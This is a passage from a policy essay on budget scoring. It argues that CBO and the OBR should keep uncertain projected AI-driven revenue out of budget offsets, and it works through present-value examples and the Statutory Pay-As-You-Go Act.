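Longer horizons would show delayed costs like those of CLASS and delayed benefits like those of retraining. For some health proposals, CBO can already estimate effects beyond ten years if Congress asks and the evidence allows. It can express them as a present value, the sum today worth as much as a series of future payments. In the retraining example, $500 a year for nineteen years has a present value of about $7,800 at an interest rate of 2 percent, which is more than the $6,000 cost. At 6 percent, the present value is only about $5,600, so the program loses money.

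A longer window would also let sponsors promise large AI gains in the 2040s, which nobody could check for many years. Congress could reduce this risk by counting long-term effects that follow mainly from a law, such as benefits that start in year six, and excluding those that depend on how fast AI improves. The test that stopped CLASS is a useful model because it applied to the program's premiums and benefits and didn't require a forecast of the whole economy.

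### Keeping projected AI gains out of the budget

The most direct protection would be a rule that projected revenue from AI cannot pay for new spending until the government has collected it. The rule should cover tax cuts too, since they would add just as much to borrowing if the revenue never came. In Britain, the OBR could publish headroom with and without its AI boost, and only the lower figure would count. The difference could be as much as £20 billion in 2030–31, nearly all of the headroom in the November 2025 budget, so a chancellor would probably resist the rule.

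If expected revenue from AI growth is too uncertain for Congress to count toward paying for a program, Congress also should not count the possible delay of that revenue against a safety rule. CBO could still publish its estimate of the delay as information, beside an estimate of the harm the rule might prevent.

A legislature can waive any of these rules. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires automatic spending cuts when new laws add to deficits. The White House budget office averages a law's cost over five years and over ten, and the cut equals the larger average, according to CBO (2025). For a law that adds $3.4 trillion over ten years, the ten-year average is $340 billion a year. But Congress often exempts bills or erases the recorded balance. Representative Andrew Clyde compared erasing the balance to shredding a credit card statement. The White House budget office generally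 relies on its own estimates rather than CBO's to enforce the act.

The rule could also block help for workers when AI was both displacing them and raising revenue. Congress could release the money once total revenue had exceeded the baseline for two years in a row, which would avoid the need to estimate AI's share of the increase. Such gains can disappear, as they did after the late 1990s, so Congress should first spend the extra money on aid that expires unless renewed, and wait longer before making permanent commitments.
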